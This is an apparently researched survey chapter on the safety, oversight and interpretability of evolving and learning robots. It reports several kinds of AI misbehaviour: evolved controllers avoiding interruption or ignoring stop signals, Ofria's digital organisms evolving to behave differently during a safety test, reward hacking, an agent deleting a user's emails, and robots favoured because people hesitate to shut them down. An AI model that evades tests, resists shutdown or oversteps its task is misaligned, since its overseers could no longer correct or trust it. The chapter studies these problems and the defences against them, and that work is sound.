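Safe Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa. When a person interrupts the robot, the algorithm updates its table with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the person forced. The example ignores the robot's random exploratory actions.

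Q-learning gives the right answer only if the program records the interruption correctly. If the program recorded that the robot had chosen to carry a box and received nothing, Q-learning would also learn that carrying boxes is worth only half a point.

The proof applies in the limit, when the robot faces a finite number of situations and tries every action in each of them infinitely often. Interruptions must not be certain from the start, because a robot that people always stop at the door can never learn what is outside. The probability that pressing the button stops the robot therefore has to start below 1 and rise gradually, which would be a safety concern for a physical robot near people. The guarantee also doesn't cover the large neural networks in most current robots.

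Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, such as REINFORCE, can easily be made safe. Without a correction, REINFORCE would probably learn the same thing as Sarsa in the example, because it uses the returns the robot actually receives. Takeovers can cause the opposite error. If long takeovers make a learner overestimate its own performance, as HIL-SERL's developers warn, it might favour situations in which people help.

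### Interrupting a population

An evolved controller often doesn't learn during its lifetime, so stopping it can't change how it behaves later. But the interruption lowers its fitness, which can change the next generation.

Suppose half of a population of warehouse controllers always work outside and the other half always stay inside. With interruptions, the controllers that work outside have an average fitness of 0.5 and those that stay inside 0.6. If the number of offspring is proportional to fitness, the controllers that stay inside make up 55% of the next generation and 86% after ten generations. Selection has shifted the population towards avoiding interruptions, although no controller learned anything about them.

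Selection would also favour a controller that ignored the stop signal, so the stop should cut power to the motors without relying on the controller.

One remedy is to leave interrupted trials out of the fitness score, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted experience can itself introduce bias. If an operator stops robots only when they are about to hit somebody, leaving out those trials hides the worst behaviour of reckless controllers. The designer needs to separate interruptions caused by outside conditions, such as rain, from those caused by the controller's mistakes, which should lower its score.

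A case in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows how selection can undermine a safety test. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

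Ofria then made the test inputs look like those of the normal environment. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates through each family line and deleting any organism that would copy itself faster than its ancestors.

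An operator can always stop a population on one computer by shutting the program down. This is harder when robots pass controllers to one another, as Watson and colleagues' light-seeking robots did, because stopping one robot doesn't remove the connection strengths it has already broadcast. The operator would have to check the other robots too.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that control is especially difficult in open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of working towards one specified result. They distinguish between three kinds of goal:

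- **The ideal objective** is what the designer really wants, including safety. For POET, it might be a robot that can walk anywhere without hurting anyone.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the algorithm rewards. POET rewards forward movement and keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard.
- **The agent's incentives** are the goals that the resulting agent acts on, if it can learn for itself. Human hunger is an example, since it helped our ancestors survive but now also leads to obesity.

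In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually an attempt to write down the ideal objective, whereas in open-ended search it is more of a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. Stricter rules might prevent harmful results, but they might also prevent the discoveries that open-ended search is used to find.

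The evidence they give from biology is mixed. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders tamed foxes within 30 generations, so people can redirect what evolution has produced. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to solve a problem did great ecological damage without solving it. Breeders chose the parents in every generation in the successful cases, while the animals in the failures bred freely after their release. This suggests that continued control over reproduction matters more than the starting conditions.

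Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether an agent should always keep to the incentives that produced it. They point out that much of what people value, such as art and justice, doesn't maximise reproduction. This is a fair point about humans, but a designer can't be sure that a robot would depart from its incentives in a way people like.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as open-ended if its products remain both novel and learnable. However many products an observer has seen, some later ones will be harder to predict, but seeing more improves the observer's predictions. One product can therefore pass a safety check because its expected harm is below a limit ε, while a later one exceeds the limit. Designers would have to keep updating both their guidance and their tests.

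Their evidence from current systems is weaker than their argument. In one example, a software agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. The user did lose control of the agent, but it was trying to complete a task, not searching for novelty.

Two points weaken the claim that creativity reduces control. First, a fixed objective doesn't guarantee control, as Krcah's jumping creatures showed. Second, a designer can limit what a system does without predicting it. POET's courses can surprise people, but their gaps can't exceed a set maximum width. In the simulations for Cully's six-legged robot, MAP-Elites had to look for a gait in which the feet never touched the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but it found one in which the robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows. The result was harmless because it stayed in the simulator until people had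 looked at it.

These limits also restrict what the search can discover, so the designer still faces the trade-off but can choose where to accept it. The robot systems described so far all have such limits and may eventually stop producing anything new, so Sheth and colleagues' definition fits them only loosely.

### Does human evolution tell us anything about trained AI?

The example of hunger is part of a wider dispute about AI. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people use contraception and pursue many other goals. Some researchers conclude that an AI could likewise end up with goals other than those it was trained for. They also expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. They see a precedent in human abilities, which grew very quickly by the standards of evolution.

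Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human progress was sudden for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Evolution makes one small change per generation, while a brain updating twice per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion. Before culture, nearly all of this learning was lost when the individual died. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than evolution alone allowed. AI developers don't discard what a model learns over billions of training steps, so Pope sees no similar sudden gain to be had from preserving it.

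He also rejects the comparison between human goals and AI goals. A trained AI that misbehaves in a new setting is still the same system, whereas a modern human has a new brain that has learned from different experiences than an ancient human's did. AI developers can also correct a system's learning as it happens, which didn't happen to individual humans during evolution.

Some of Pope's critics accept that evolution is a poor model of AI training but still expect a sharp change. They argue that the important factor is autonomous learning, which requires producing new ideas, recognising the good ones and building on them indefinitely. Humans developed science and nuclear weapons with much the same brains as 100,000 years ago and without training data from outside humanity. An AI that could do all three would keep changing its own ideas and options, so tests done before it gained these abilities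 might be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether experience with earlier systems will apply to later ones. Pope expects methods for aligning AI to keep working through most improvements, and thinks developers can test this as they go. His critics reply that such tests can't be conclusive until an AI learns autonomously. Pope partly agrees when it comes to AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data. He considers these riskier because the feedback could lead them away from human values, but he thinks the risk is manageable.

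Evolution is more than an analogy for some robots, such as the Cyber Rodents, which learned from rewards that evolution had set. If people moved such a robot to a place where its evolved rewards no longer helped it survive, it would still learn to pursue them. This supports the concern about goals, but it does not support the prediction of a sudden jump in ability, because the robots had far fewer than a billion learning steps per generation.

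A more pessimistic view is that no control system can contain evolutionary feedback in the long run. Machines that help produce other machines will vary, and variants whose effects help them persist will become more common. Selection acts on all of these effects, but a control system can correct only those it detects, so undetected harmful effects would accumulate.

Ofria's organisms illustrate the mechanism, since they got past two versions of his test. The third version worked because he could measure every organism and its ancestors, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that control must fail, though people would rarely have such complete information outside a computer. In the robot experiments so far, a controller spreads only when a program or another robot copies it, and people decide which programs and robots can do that. The argument would apply more strongly to machines that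 built and repaired one another without people. The Triangle of Life would make such machines possible if its production system ran unattended.

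## Physical safety and oversight of robots that keep changing

A robot can hurt somebody while it is practising, or after months of safe work, when an update changes behaviour that people had already tested. During practice, most safeguards check the robot's individual movements. If the robot keeps learning after deployment, a person or an automated system also has to check each update before the robot uses it.

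### Putting a limit on harm

A designer can subtract points for collisions, but a large enough reward can still make them worthwhile. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points per parcel and loses 20 per collision. If rushing lets it deliver five more parcels an hour but causes one more collision, it gains 30 points an hour.

A constrained Markov decision process avoids this trade by counting harm separately. Each harmful event adds to a cost, and the learner has to

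maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is a limit the designer sets. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) require every policy the robot uses while learning, not just the final one, to keep J_c within d.

The limit applies to the average cost across trials, so if a collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, a policy that collides in one trial out of ten meets the limit. The designer can give serious collisions a higher cost, but has to decide beforehand how much worse they are. Wendl and colleagues do not limit the probability of reaching particular dangerous states, which they leave to future work.

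SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, a program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. Suppose the limit d is 1 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.3. A forecast of 0.5 brings the total to 0.8, so the robot goes ahead, but a forecast of 0.8 brings it to 1.1, so the cautious policy takes over. The forecast is higher in unfamiliar situations.

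Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout learning and finally scored about twice as much as the cautious policy. They also prove that the limit holds with high probability in every trial. But someone has to establish the proof's two assumptions, that the cautious policy is already safe on the real robot and that the model estimates its uncertainty correctly.

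### Hard limits and action filters

Fixed limits are simpler. In *GAINS* (2026), a training attempt ends if the robot leaves its workspace, moves too fast or collides with itself. ENPIRE's developers froze similar limits so that its coding agents couldn't loosen them. Ending an attempt prevents further damage, but only after the robot has broken a limit.

An action filter checks each movement before the robot makes it and replaces it with a safer one if necessary. The filter can work without changing the learning method, whereas a cost limit changes what the robot learns. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) makes the same distinction between training-time methods and execution-time filters.

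One filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) predicts whether the robot can still reach a known safe state within a set number of steps. If not, the filter substitutes a fallback action. For a simulated car, standing still is a safe state, and this filter prevented every safety violation. A humanoid in mid-stride lacks this easy option because it may fall over if its motors stop.

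A filter also protects only against the hazards its designer specified. In simulations in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one filtered learner never broke a protected limit on six control tasks, but it broke limits on speed and angle that the filter didn't cover. Learners trained with a penalty for breaking any limit eventually broke none. During training, however, the filter could protect better. On a flying task where it covered every limit, the filtered learner made 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 and 24.5 for two penalty-based methods. A designer therefore has good reason to combine a filter with penalties.

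### Counting violations on a real robot

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to plug a USB connector into a motherboard slot. The arm had to avoid pressing too hard and stay out of forbidden areas around the board.

For each proposed movement, the filter uses a neural network to estimate the risk of a later violation and how well the network's training data support that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy moves the arm somewhere safer. People had recorded 200 recoveries from near-failures to train this policy, so the robot didn't have to learn recovery by trial and error.

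Each method had three training sessions of three hours, with 50 test attempts after each session. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Filter with a standard risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, using risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

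The full filter cut unsafe events by 73% compared with no safety layer, and the robot also learned the task better. Three sessions per method is a small sample, but the counts varied little between sessions. Even with the filter, there were 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes. That rate may be tolerable when the usual damage is to a USB port, but not when the robot works next to people.

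The filter was also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It recognised 82% of unsafe attempts in the usual set-up, but only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu say that it can't guarantee zero violations. The filter takes over some of the operator's work during practice, but people first have to record the recoveries and label examples of failure.

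### Why a population is harder to protect

When a reinforcement learner changes one policy in small steps, tests of the old version say something about the new one. The operator can also stop after a near miss and correct the policy before it tries again. In an evolving population, a near miss by one controller says much less about the next. If each new controller has a 1% chance of damaging something, and these chances are independent, a generation of 100 has a 63% chance of causing damage at least once:

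1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If all the controllers use the same body, fixed limits on speed and force can protect against all of them. But a safety filter can also hide a dangerous controller from selection, because the controller may still get a high fitness if the filter repeatedly intervenes. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the records omit interventions, success with help can look like evidence that a policy is safe by itself. Designers should therefore record every intervention and count it against the controller.

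Even fixed limits become unreliable when a robot's body changes. If a limb doubles in length while its joint turns at the same speed, its tip moves twice as fast and, for the same mass at the tip, hits with four times the energy. A recovery movement that steadies one body may tip another over, and a new body has no recorded recoveries. Using a small, light robot such as the Khepera is therefore still one of the best safeguards for these experiments.

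### What simulation solves

With simulation, most of these failures happen in a computer, where they do no physical harm. A designer can test thousands of bodies there and discard the ones that fall over or move too fast before anyone builds them.

A simulator contains only the hazards that somebody put into it. If nobody has modelled a person reaching across the table, the simulation will not fail a controller that would hit that person. Evolution can also exploit errors in the simulated physics, as in the cases of reward hacking.

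*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots inside a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The researchers then tested the method on real robot arms surrounded by obstacles. The arms completed 76% of attempts on average, but only 70% without breaking a safety rule. This was the best result among the methods compared, although there were few trials. The first physical trials of a policy trained in simulation therefore still need hard limits and someone who can stop the robot.

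### Checking an update before the robot adopts it

Nguyen and colleagues consider humanoids that keep learning for years after deployment. They propose that a robot should adopt a change only if it falls within an "admissible region", which they define by safety requirements and limits set by people. Their framework has five layers:

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Limits the size of one update, so that people can detect and reverse a bad one | After a gripper replacement, allow only small changes to grasping at first |
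| Verification gate | Tests the updated robot in a simulator or learned world model | Try a new walking policy on simulated stairs |
| Monotonicity | Rejects an update that makes a protected safety skill worse | Keep the ability to stop for a person |
| Alignment | Compares the robot's new goals with what its operator and users want | Inspect a reward that the robot's own software wrote |
| Human envelope | Lets people pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts | Lock a walking controller that has passed its tests |

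An update has to pass the checks in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. The human envelope applies throughout the process and after the robot has adopted an update. If everything else fails, a system such as SafeFall can limit the damage to the robot. It predicts when a humanoid can no longer avoid falling, then makes it fall in a way that protects its vulnerable parts. It does not protect a person standing underneath. Its developers tested it on a full-sized humanoid in falls at 3 metres per second.

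In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues identify a gap in existing safeguards: they found no humanoid system that explicitly enforces monotonicity. A check on average performance would accept, for example, an update that raises a robot's average success at housework from 80% to 88% but reduces how often it stops for a child from 99% of tests to 90%.

Monotonicity, the rule that an update must not make a protected skill worse, is hard to enforce because serious failures should be rare, and rare failures take many trials to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a skill fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure, repeated for every protected skill after every update. The rule also can't forbid all forgetting, because a robot has to discard outdated knowledge about its surroundings and its own body.

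Current safeguards also largely ignore wear, repairs and new parts, as well as errors in the robot's stored model of its body. If a joint has worn loose and the model doesn't include the change, the verification gate tests the robot as it was before the wear.

### Is the check any better than its model?

The main objection to checking updates in a world model is that a wrong prediction may produce no sign of failure, so a bad update can pass the check and reach the physical robot. Nguyen and colleagues accept this objection. RESET's programs likewise passed practice in a faulty scene but mostly failed in the correct one.

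Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only small updates when the model is uncertain. This helps if the model's uncertainty estimates are high where its predictions are unreliable. But SEVI missed many more unsafe attempts in unfamiliar conditions, even though it estimated its own uncertainty. An update that passes a simulated check should therefore go through a restricted physical trial before it is used around people.

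Zhou and colleagues add that if one learned model both proposes actions and judges their safety, the same mistake can affect both. This is another reason to have an independent evaluator. They also point out that risk accumulates over updates. If δₖ is an upper limit on the chance of a physical violation in round k, then

chance of any violation in K rounds ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

With a 1% risk per update and weekly updates, the upper bound on the total risk reaches 52% after a year. If the risks are independent, the actual chance is 41%. The limits also go out of date when the robot or its surroundings change. Zhou and colleagues therefore want records that link each version of the robot to its safety tests, so people know which tests to repeat after a change.

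### Robots that reproduce

Nobody can inspect every future version of a robot population that builds its own successors. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, call this "second order engineering", because people design a system that designs the robots. They describe three dangers:

- **Multiplication:** the robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials.
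- **Maladaptation:** selection for a task favours harmful ways of doing it, such as cutting up car tyres for rubber.
- **Domination:** the robots become so capable that they arrange people's lives, perhaps benevolently, and people lose some of their autonomy.

They argue that the robots wouldn't need human-level intelligence to do harm, since a locust plague doesn't either.

Eiben and colleagues want "meaningful human control" of such a population, but they don't expect anyone to steer it directly. They take two conditions for this control from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The system has to act in line with human interests, and its behaviour has to be traceable to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally.

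Without such a person there may be a responsibility gap, where somebody should answer for a serious risk but it is unclear who. The designer of a mutation program may have been unable to foresee what a robot would do ten generations later. Eiben and colleagues think that monitoring could largely meet the condition about human interests, but they concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the condition about traceability.

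Eiben and colleagues mainly propose allowing robots to reproduce only in a central facility. Its staff could cap the number of robots built per day, test each new robot before release, and halt production with a "kill switch". They could also inspect a robot's genome and delete it before a machine builds the body, or control the supply of a part that every robot needs. The researchers also suggest forecasting the course of evolution and giving robots safe values. But accurate forecasts are not yet possible, and mutations could change the values, so staff would have to check them in every new robot.

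Central production seems the most dependable of these measures because it doesn't rely on the robots' cooperation. But it controls only the robots' bodies, so it couldn't stop them from passing controllers to one another. Halting production also leaves existing robots running, so each needs its own stop mechanism.

Eiben and colleagues argue that even if these dangers seem far-fetched now, safeguards will probably come too late if people wait for the technology to mature. In 2021 they expected the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously within a decade. A 2019 project could already assemble robots without manual work, but it needed ready-made processors, batteries and motors. As long as people control the supply of those parts, robots are unlikely to multiply out of control. Maladaptation, which is reward hacking in a physical robot, can happen even if robots never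 make their own parts.

People may also become fond of the robots and hesitate to use the kill switch, and evolution could favour features, such as big eyes, that make people hesitate longer. Some people may come to see an evolved population as a form of life that deserves protection. Eiben and colleagues leave open whether ending it would be more like switching off a machine or killing a living being. Halting production is arguably less morally worrying than shutting down existing robots, because it destroys none of them.

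### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Its main rules apply from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In December 2026, manufacturers are still working under the older Machinery Directive.

The EU's new machinery regulation requires an outside body to assess six kinds of high-risk product. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, one of them is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems in general to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct it at all times. Software that performs a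 safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in behaviour.

The outside assessment covers only systems that perform a safety function. A commercial version of SEVI's filter would probably need one, while a policy that only plugs in the connector probably wouldn't. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stopped learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. Its interpretation is not a legal ruling, and would create more work for testing companies.

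In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are dedicated standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can use the relevant standards under the AI Act to show compliance.

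Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, and workers can die if it fails. The concern is reasonable, but the change doesn't by itself lengthen the gap in protection, because the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products would also apply only from 2 August 2028. Whether workers end up with weaker protection depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

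Industrial robots also have an international standard, ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers complete installations, including those where people work alongside robots. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that their robots are safe.

Nguyen and colleagues say that robot safety standards assume a machine whose behaviour is fixed and certified before deployment, and offer no clear way to recertify one that keeps changing. The Machinery Regulation goes further and covers changes that the manufacturer can foresee. An unplanned change that creates a new hazard can count as a "substantial modification", and whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. This rule works when a person rewires a machine, but it is much less clear who made the change when the robot's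 own software wrote, tested and adopted it.

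## Interpretability: understanding what the robot learned

Safety tests can show that an updated robot still stops for people, but not what makes it stop. Interpretability is the extent to which people can work out why a controller does what it does. They can examine the controller itself, its history of changes, the score it learned from, or only its behaviour.

Suppose Carbot reaches the lamp but always turns left first. The score shows that reaching the lamp earned points. Saved copies of the network show when the left turn appeared, and test drives show how often it happens. Finding what triggers the turn requires examining the controller itself, which is a list of connection strengths.

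### Are evolved controllers harder to understand?

Godzik and colleagues complained that the results of black-box evolution are extremely difficult to understand, whether the robots succeed or fail. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same complaint about reinforcement learning. Both complaints concern neural networks, so neither shows that one training method produces results that are harder to understand than the other's. A fair test requires training the same kind of network with both methods.

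Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came close to such a test. They compared seven algorithms on Atari video games, two of them evolutionary, using nearly the same network for all. The network's first layer has filters that respond to small patterns in the image. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced filters that resembled edge detectors, while evolved filters were less regular, even when the game scores were competitive. The researchers also found a unit that responded to submarines in one reinforcement learner, but found no similarly specialised unit in the evolved networks. This is some evidence that evolution makes networks harder to interpret, though the researchers made most of these comparisons by eye.

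*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of networks that each draw a single picture. Some were evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures would have offspring, and others were trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the evolved networks, separate parts tended to control separate features of the picture. The networks trained by gradient descent split one feature among several parts and mixed unrelated features together.

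However, Picbreeder had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues expect the same disorder when evolution optimises for a single objective, as it does in most robot experiments. How the designer directs the search may therefore matter as much as the choice of optimiser, though neither study tested robots.

### How one evolved network works

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) devotes 35 journal pages to one evolved network of 14 neurons. The network controlled a simulated agent with seven distance sensors, which moved sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent scored 97% on 10,000 random trials.

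Beer first studied the agent's behaviour and found that it centred itself under an object, moved back and forth, and then stayed or left. To find out how it told the shapes apart, Beer tested circles with some of the diamond's corners added. A corner on either side made the agent leave, while the corner facing it made little difference, so the main cue was width. Circles were 30 units wide and diamonds 42, and the agent switched from catching objects to avoiding them at about 33. Oddly, it also caught many objects about 40 units wide.

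Beer then calculated how the agent would eventually move if an object stayed still at each possible position. The agent's neurons respond with a delay, so it overshoots the object and turns back several times. Under a circle, it ends up in a zone where the sensors suppress the neurons that drive it sideways, so it stops. With a wider object, the surrounding zones that push the agent away are larger, so it usually leaves before it can stop. At about 40 units, it happens to get caught in the stopping zone one pass earlier.

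This explanation implied that the agent would also catch objects in two ranges of still greater width, and it did. Beer also correctly predicted that briefly cutting one connection, just as the agent was about to stop, would make it avoid circles. Confirmed predictions like these are much better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of what the neurons do.

The effort is hard to repeat for every controller. Even this small system has 16 changing quantities, too many to picture at once, and Beer didn't know whether other networks evolved for the task worked the same way. Cliff, Husbands and Harvey's earlier *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (1992) also covered only two of many evolved networks.

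A quicker method is to disable parts of a network and measure the effect. This shows which parts matter but not how they work. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) used this method on a simulated robot that had to remember its way through a maze. Disabling the evolved connections into, within or out of the network hurt performance in each case.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning are also hard to understand, so *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) used methods from neuroscience to study ones trained to walk. Like Beer's agent, these controllers use networks that feed their activity back into themselves.

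### Controllers written as rules or programs

Designers can avoid much of this work by choosing a controller that people can read. In *Evolving Robots*, Lee (1997) used genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of connection strengths. Each controller was a tree of logical operations that compared sensor readings with one another or with fixed thresholds. For a Khepera that had to push a box towards a light, Lee evolved separate controllers for pushing and for circling the box, plus an "arbitrator" that chose between them. A plot of the arbitrator's output shows which controller was active at each moment. Lee considered the result understandable to the designer.

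Godzik and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a more readable controller. Their symbolic controller output a direction (forward, backward, left or right) and an amount, while an ordinary network set the two wheel speeds.

Language models can now write entire controllers. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly revise Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft, keeping those with higher fitness. The best program has 59 lines, with separate rules for three ranges of height. Close to the ground, for example, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling too fast. The simplified version that the researchers printed has no rule that checks for tilt during this last phase. A reader can look for such a rule in the full program and, if it is missing, add one without retraining.

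In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* (2026), Sun, Guo and colleagues, who are not the team behind RESET, used language-model agents to program a simulated swimmer with two joints. The swimmer must reach a target in the turbulent water behind four cylinders. The best program has 244 lines.

| Test | Readable controller | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
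| Godzik and colleagues: avoiding obstacles | 1,197 points | 1,132 points |
| Godzik and colleagues: finding the charger | 5,902 points | 6,044 points |
| Guo and colleagues: average landing reward | 144 | 214 |
| Guo and colleagues: successful landings | 70% | 60% |
| Sun and colleagues: reaching the target in changed conditions | 52 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The symbolic controller's 2% loss on the charger task was well within the variation between runs. With twice as many generations, it passed 6,200 points, while the ordinary network had stopped improving, so the main drawback was slower learning. But only its output is easy to read, because a neural network still chooses the action.

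On the landing task, the success rates make the program look safer than it is. A landing counts as successful if it earns at least 200 points. Successes in 70% of attempts therefore contribute at least 140 points to the program's average of 143.6, which means that the other 30% averaged at most 12 points:

(143.6 − 140) / 0.3 = 12

PPO's failures were probably milder, since its average was higher. If the researchers measured the success rates over ten landings, as they did when scoring programs during the search, the difference between 70% and 60% is one landing.

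Sun and colleagues report the strongest result in favour of readable code. Five programs and five PPO networks all reached the target under the original conditions. The researchers then moved the target or the cylinders, removed some cylinders, or changed the speed of the water. The programs usually still succeeded, while the networks always failed. However, the agents could consult a collection of knowledge about fish swimming and feedback control, which may explain the programs' advantage better than the use of code.

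Programs can also grow until they are hard to follow. The landing program shrank from 80 lines to 59 with further search, but the swimmer's program grew to 7.3 times its starting length. Sun and colleagues could read the code to choose which parts to test, but they had to remove those parts to find out what they did. When they removed the steering towards the target, the swimmer never reached it. Removing one refinement of the steering delayed the swimmer considerably, while removing several other rules made almost no difference.

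### Reading and steering VLAs

Nobody can understand a vision-language-action model by reading its connection strengths one by one, since the larger models have billions of them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five of these models. They recorded a network's internal activity while a robot did task A, then wrote it over the same network's activity while the robot looked at a different scene and had instructions for task B.

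If the copied activity stood for an idea such as "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene, but the arm should repeat its old path if the activity stood for positions. In simulation with π0.5, the movement followed the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts.

A real arm running π0.5 also switched to the copied task, in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never switched in 49 attempts without the copied activity. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts.

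Grant and colleagues conclude that these models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why moving an object a few centimetres can make them fail. Their experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. They replaced activity in two late layers of the part that generates movements, where the model has probably already turned the scene into a path. Without the replacement, the real arm went to the moved object. The late layers therefore hold coordinates, but the model as a whole can still use the scene to choose them.

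The effect also varied between models. It was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. X-VLA's figure of 99.8% leaves out the 60% of time steps in which the movement resembled both tasks about equally.

Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the robot uses it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) looks for the places in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 where changes to an instruction affect the action. A simple readout could identify the type of instruction from the network's activity with over 99% accuracy, yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 97% of 30 attempts.

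Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. But switching off a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, depending on the model. This is probably because several features carry the same concept.

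An apparently accurate summary of a model's activity can also leave out information the robot needs. When the researchers averaged π0.5's activity over the 50 steps of a planned movement, the autoencoders reproduced over 95% of the variation in that average, but putting the result back into the model cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%.

Some of these methods can change behaviour without retraining. Grant and colleagues describe how *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) changed a robot's speed and how high it lifted objects by fixing the activity of selected units. *RoboIRS* (2026) adjusts the activity between two layers while the robot is working. Such steering could let an operator correct a robot quickly, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025)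 notes that closed models may not allow this access, so a company that buys a robot may depend on the manufacturer to inspect it.

### What a readable score leaves hidden

Anyone who can program can inspect Eureka's reward code, but the policies it trains are still neural networks. Someone who reads a reward can catch a mistake before training, such as RoboGen's reward for unfolding a chair that the robot was supposed to fold, but can't tell from the reward which of several high-scoring behaviours the robot learned.

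Godzik and colleagues' formula for obstacle avoidance was short, but they were surprised when robots exploited it by driving back and forth. Because the actions were readable, the researchers could see which two commands the robot was alternating. A version without the backward command couldn't exploit the formula this way.

Like a score, a training program doesn't show how the resulting policy will behave in a particular situation. ENPIRE's code changes record which penalties and data the agents tried, but someone still has to test the policy to learn how it handles a bent pin.

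### Lineages and logs

Comparing saved versions of a program can narrow down which change produced a behaviour. Sun and colleagues kept every program with its score and simulation record. In one run, the sixth round reorganised the steering, and the simulated swimmer then reached the target from all three starting conditions. The seventh round changed only the timing of the steering within each body wave, which made the swimmer about 20% faster.

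Such records can mislead people who read them as explanations. Several rules kept reappearing in the swimmer's best programs, which suggests that they were useful, but removing any one of them from the final program hardly mattered. Sun and colleagues think the rules may work only in combination. They may also have survived just because good programs happened to contain them. An agent's notes about its changes have a similar weakness, since they record what it expected a change to do.

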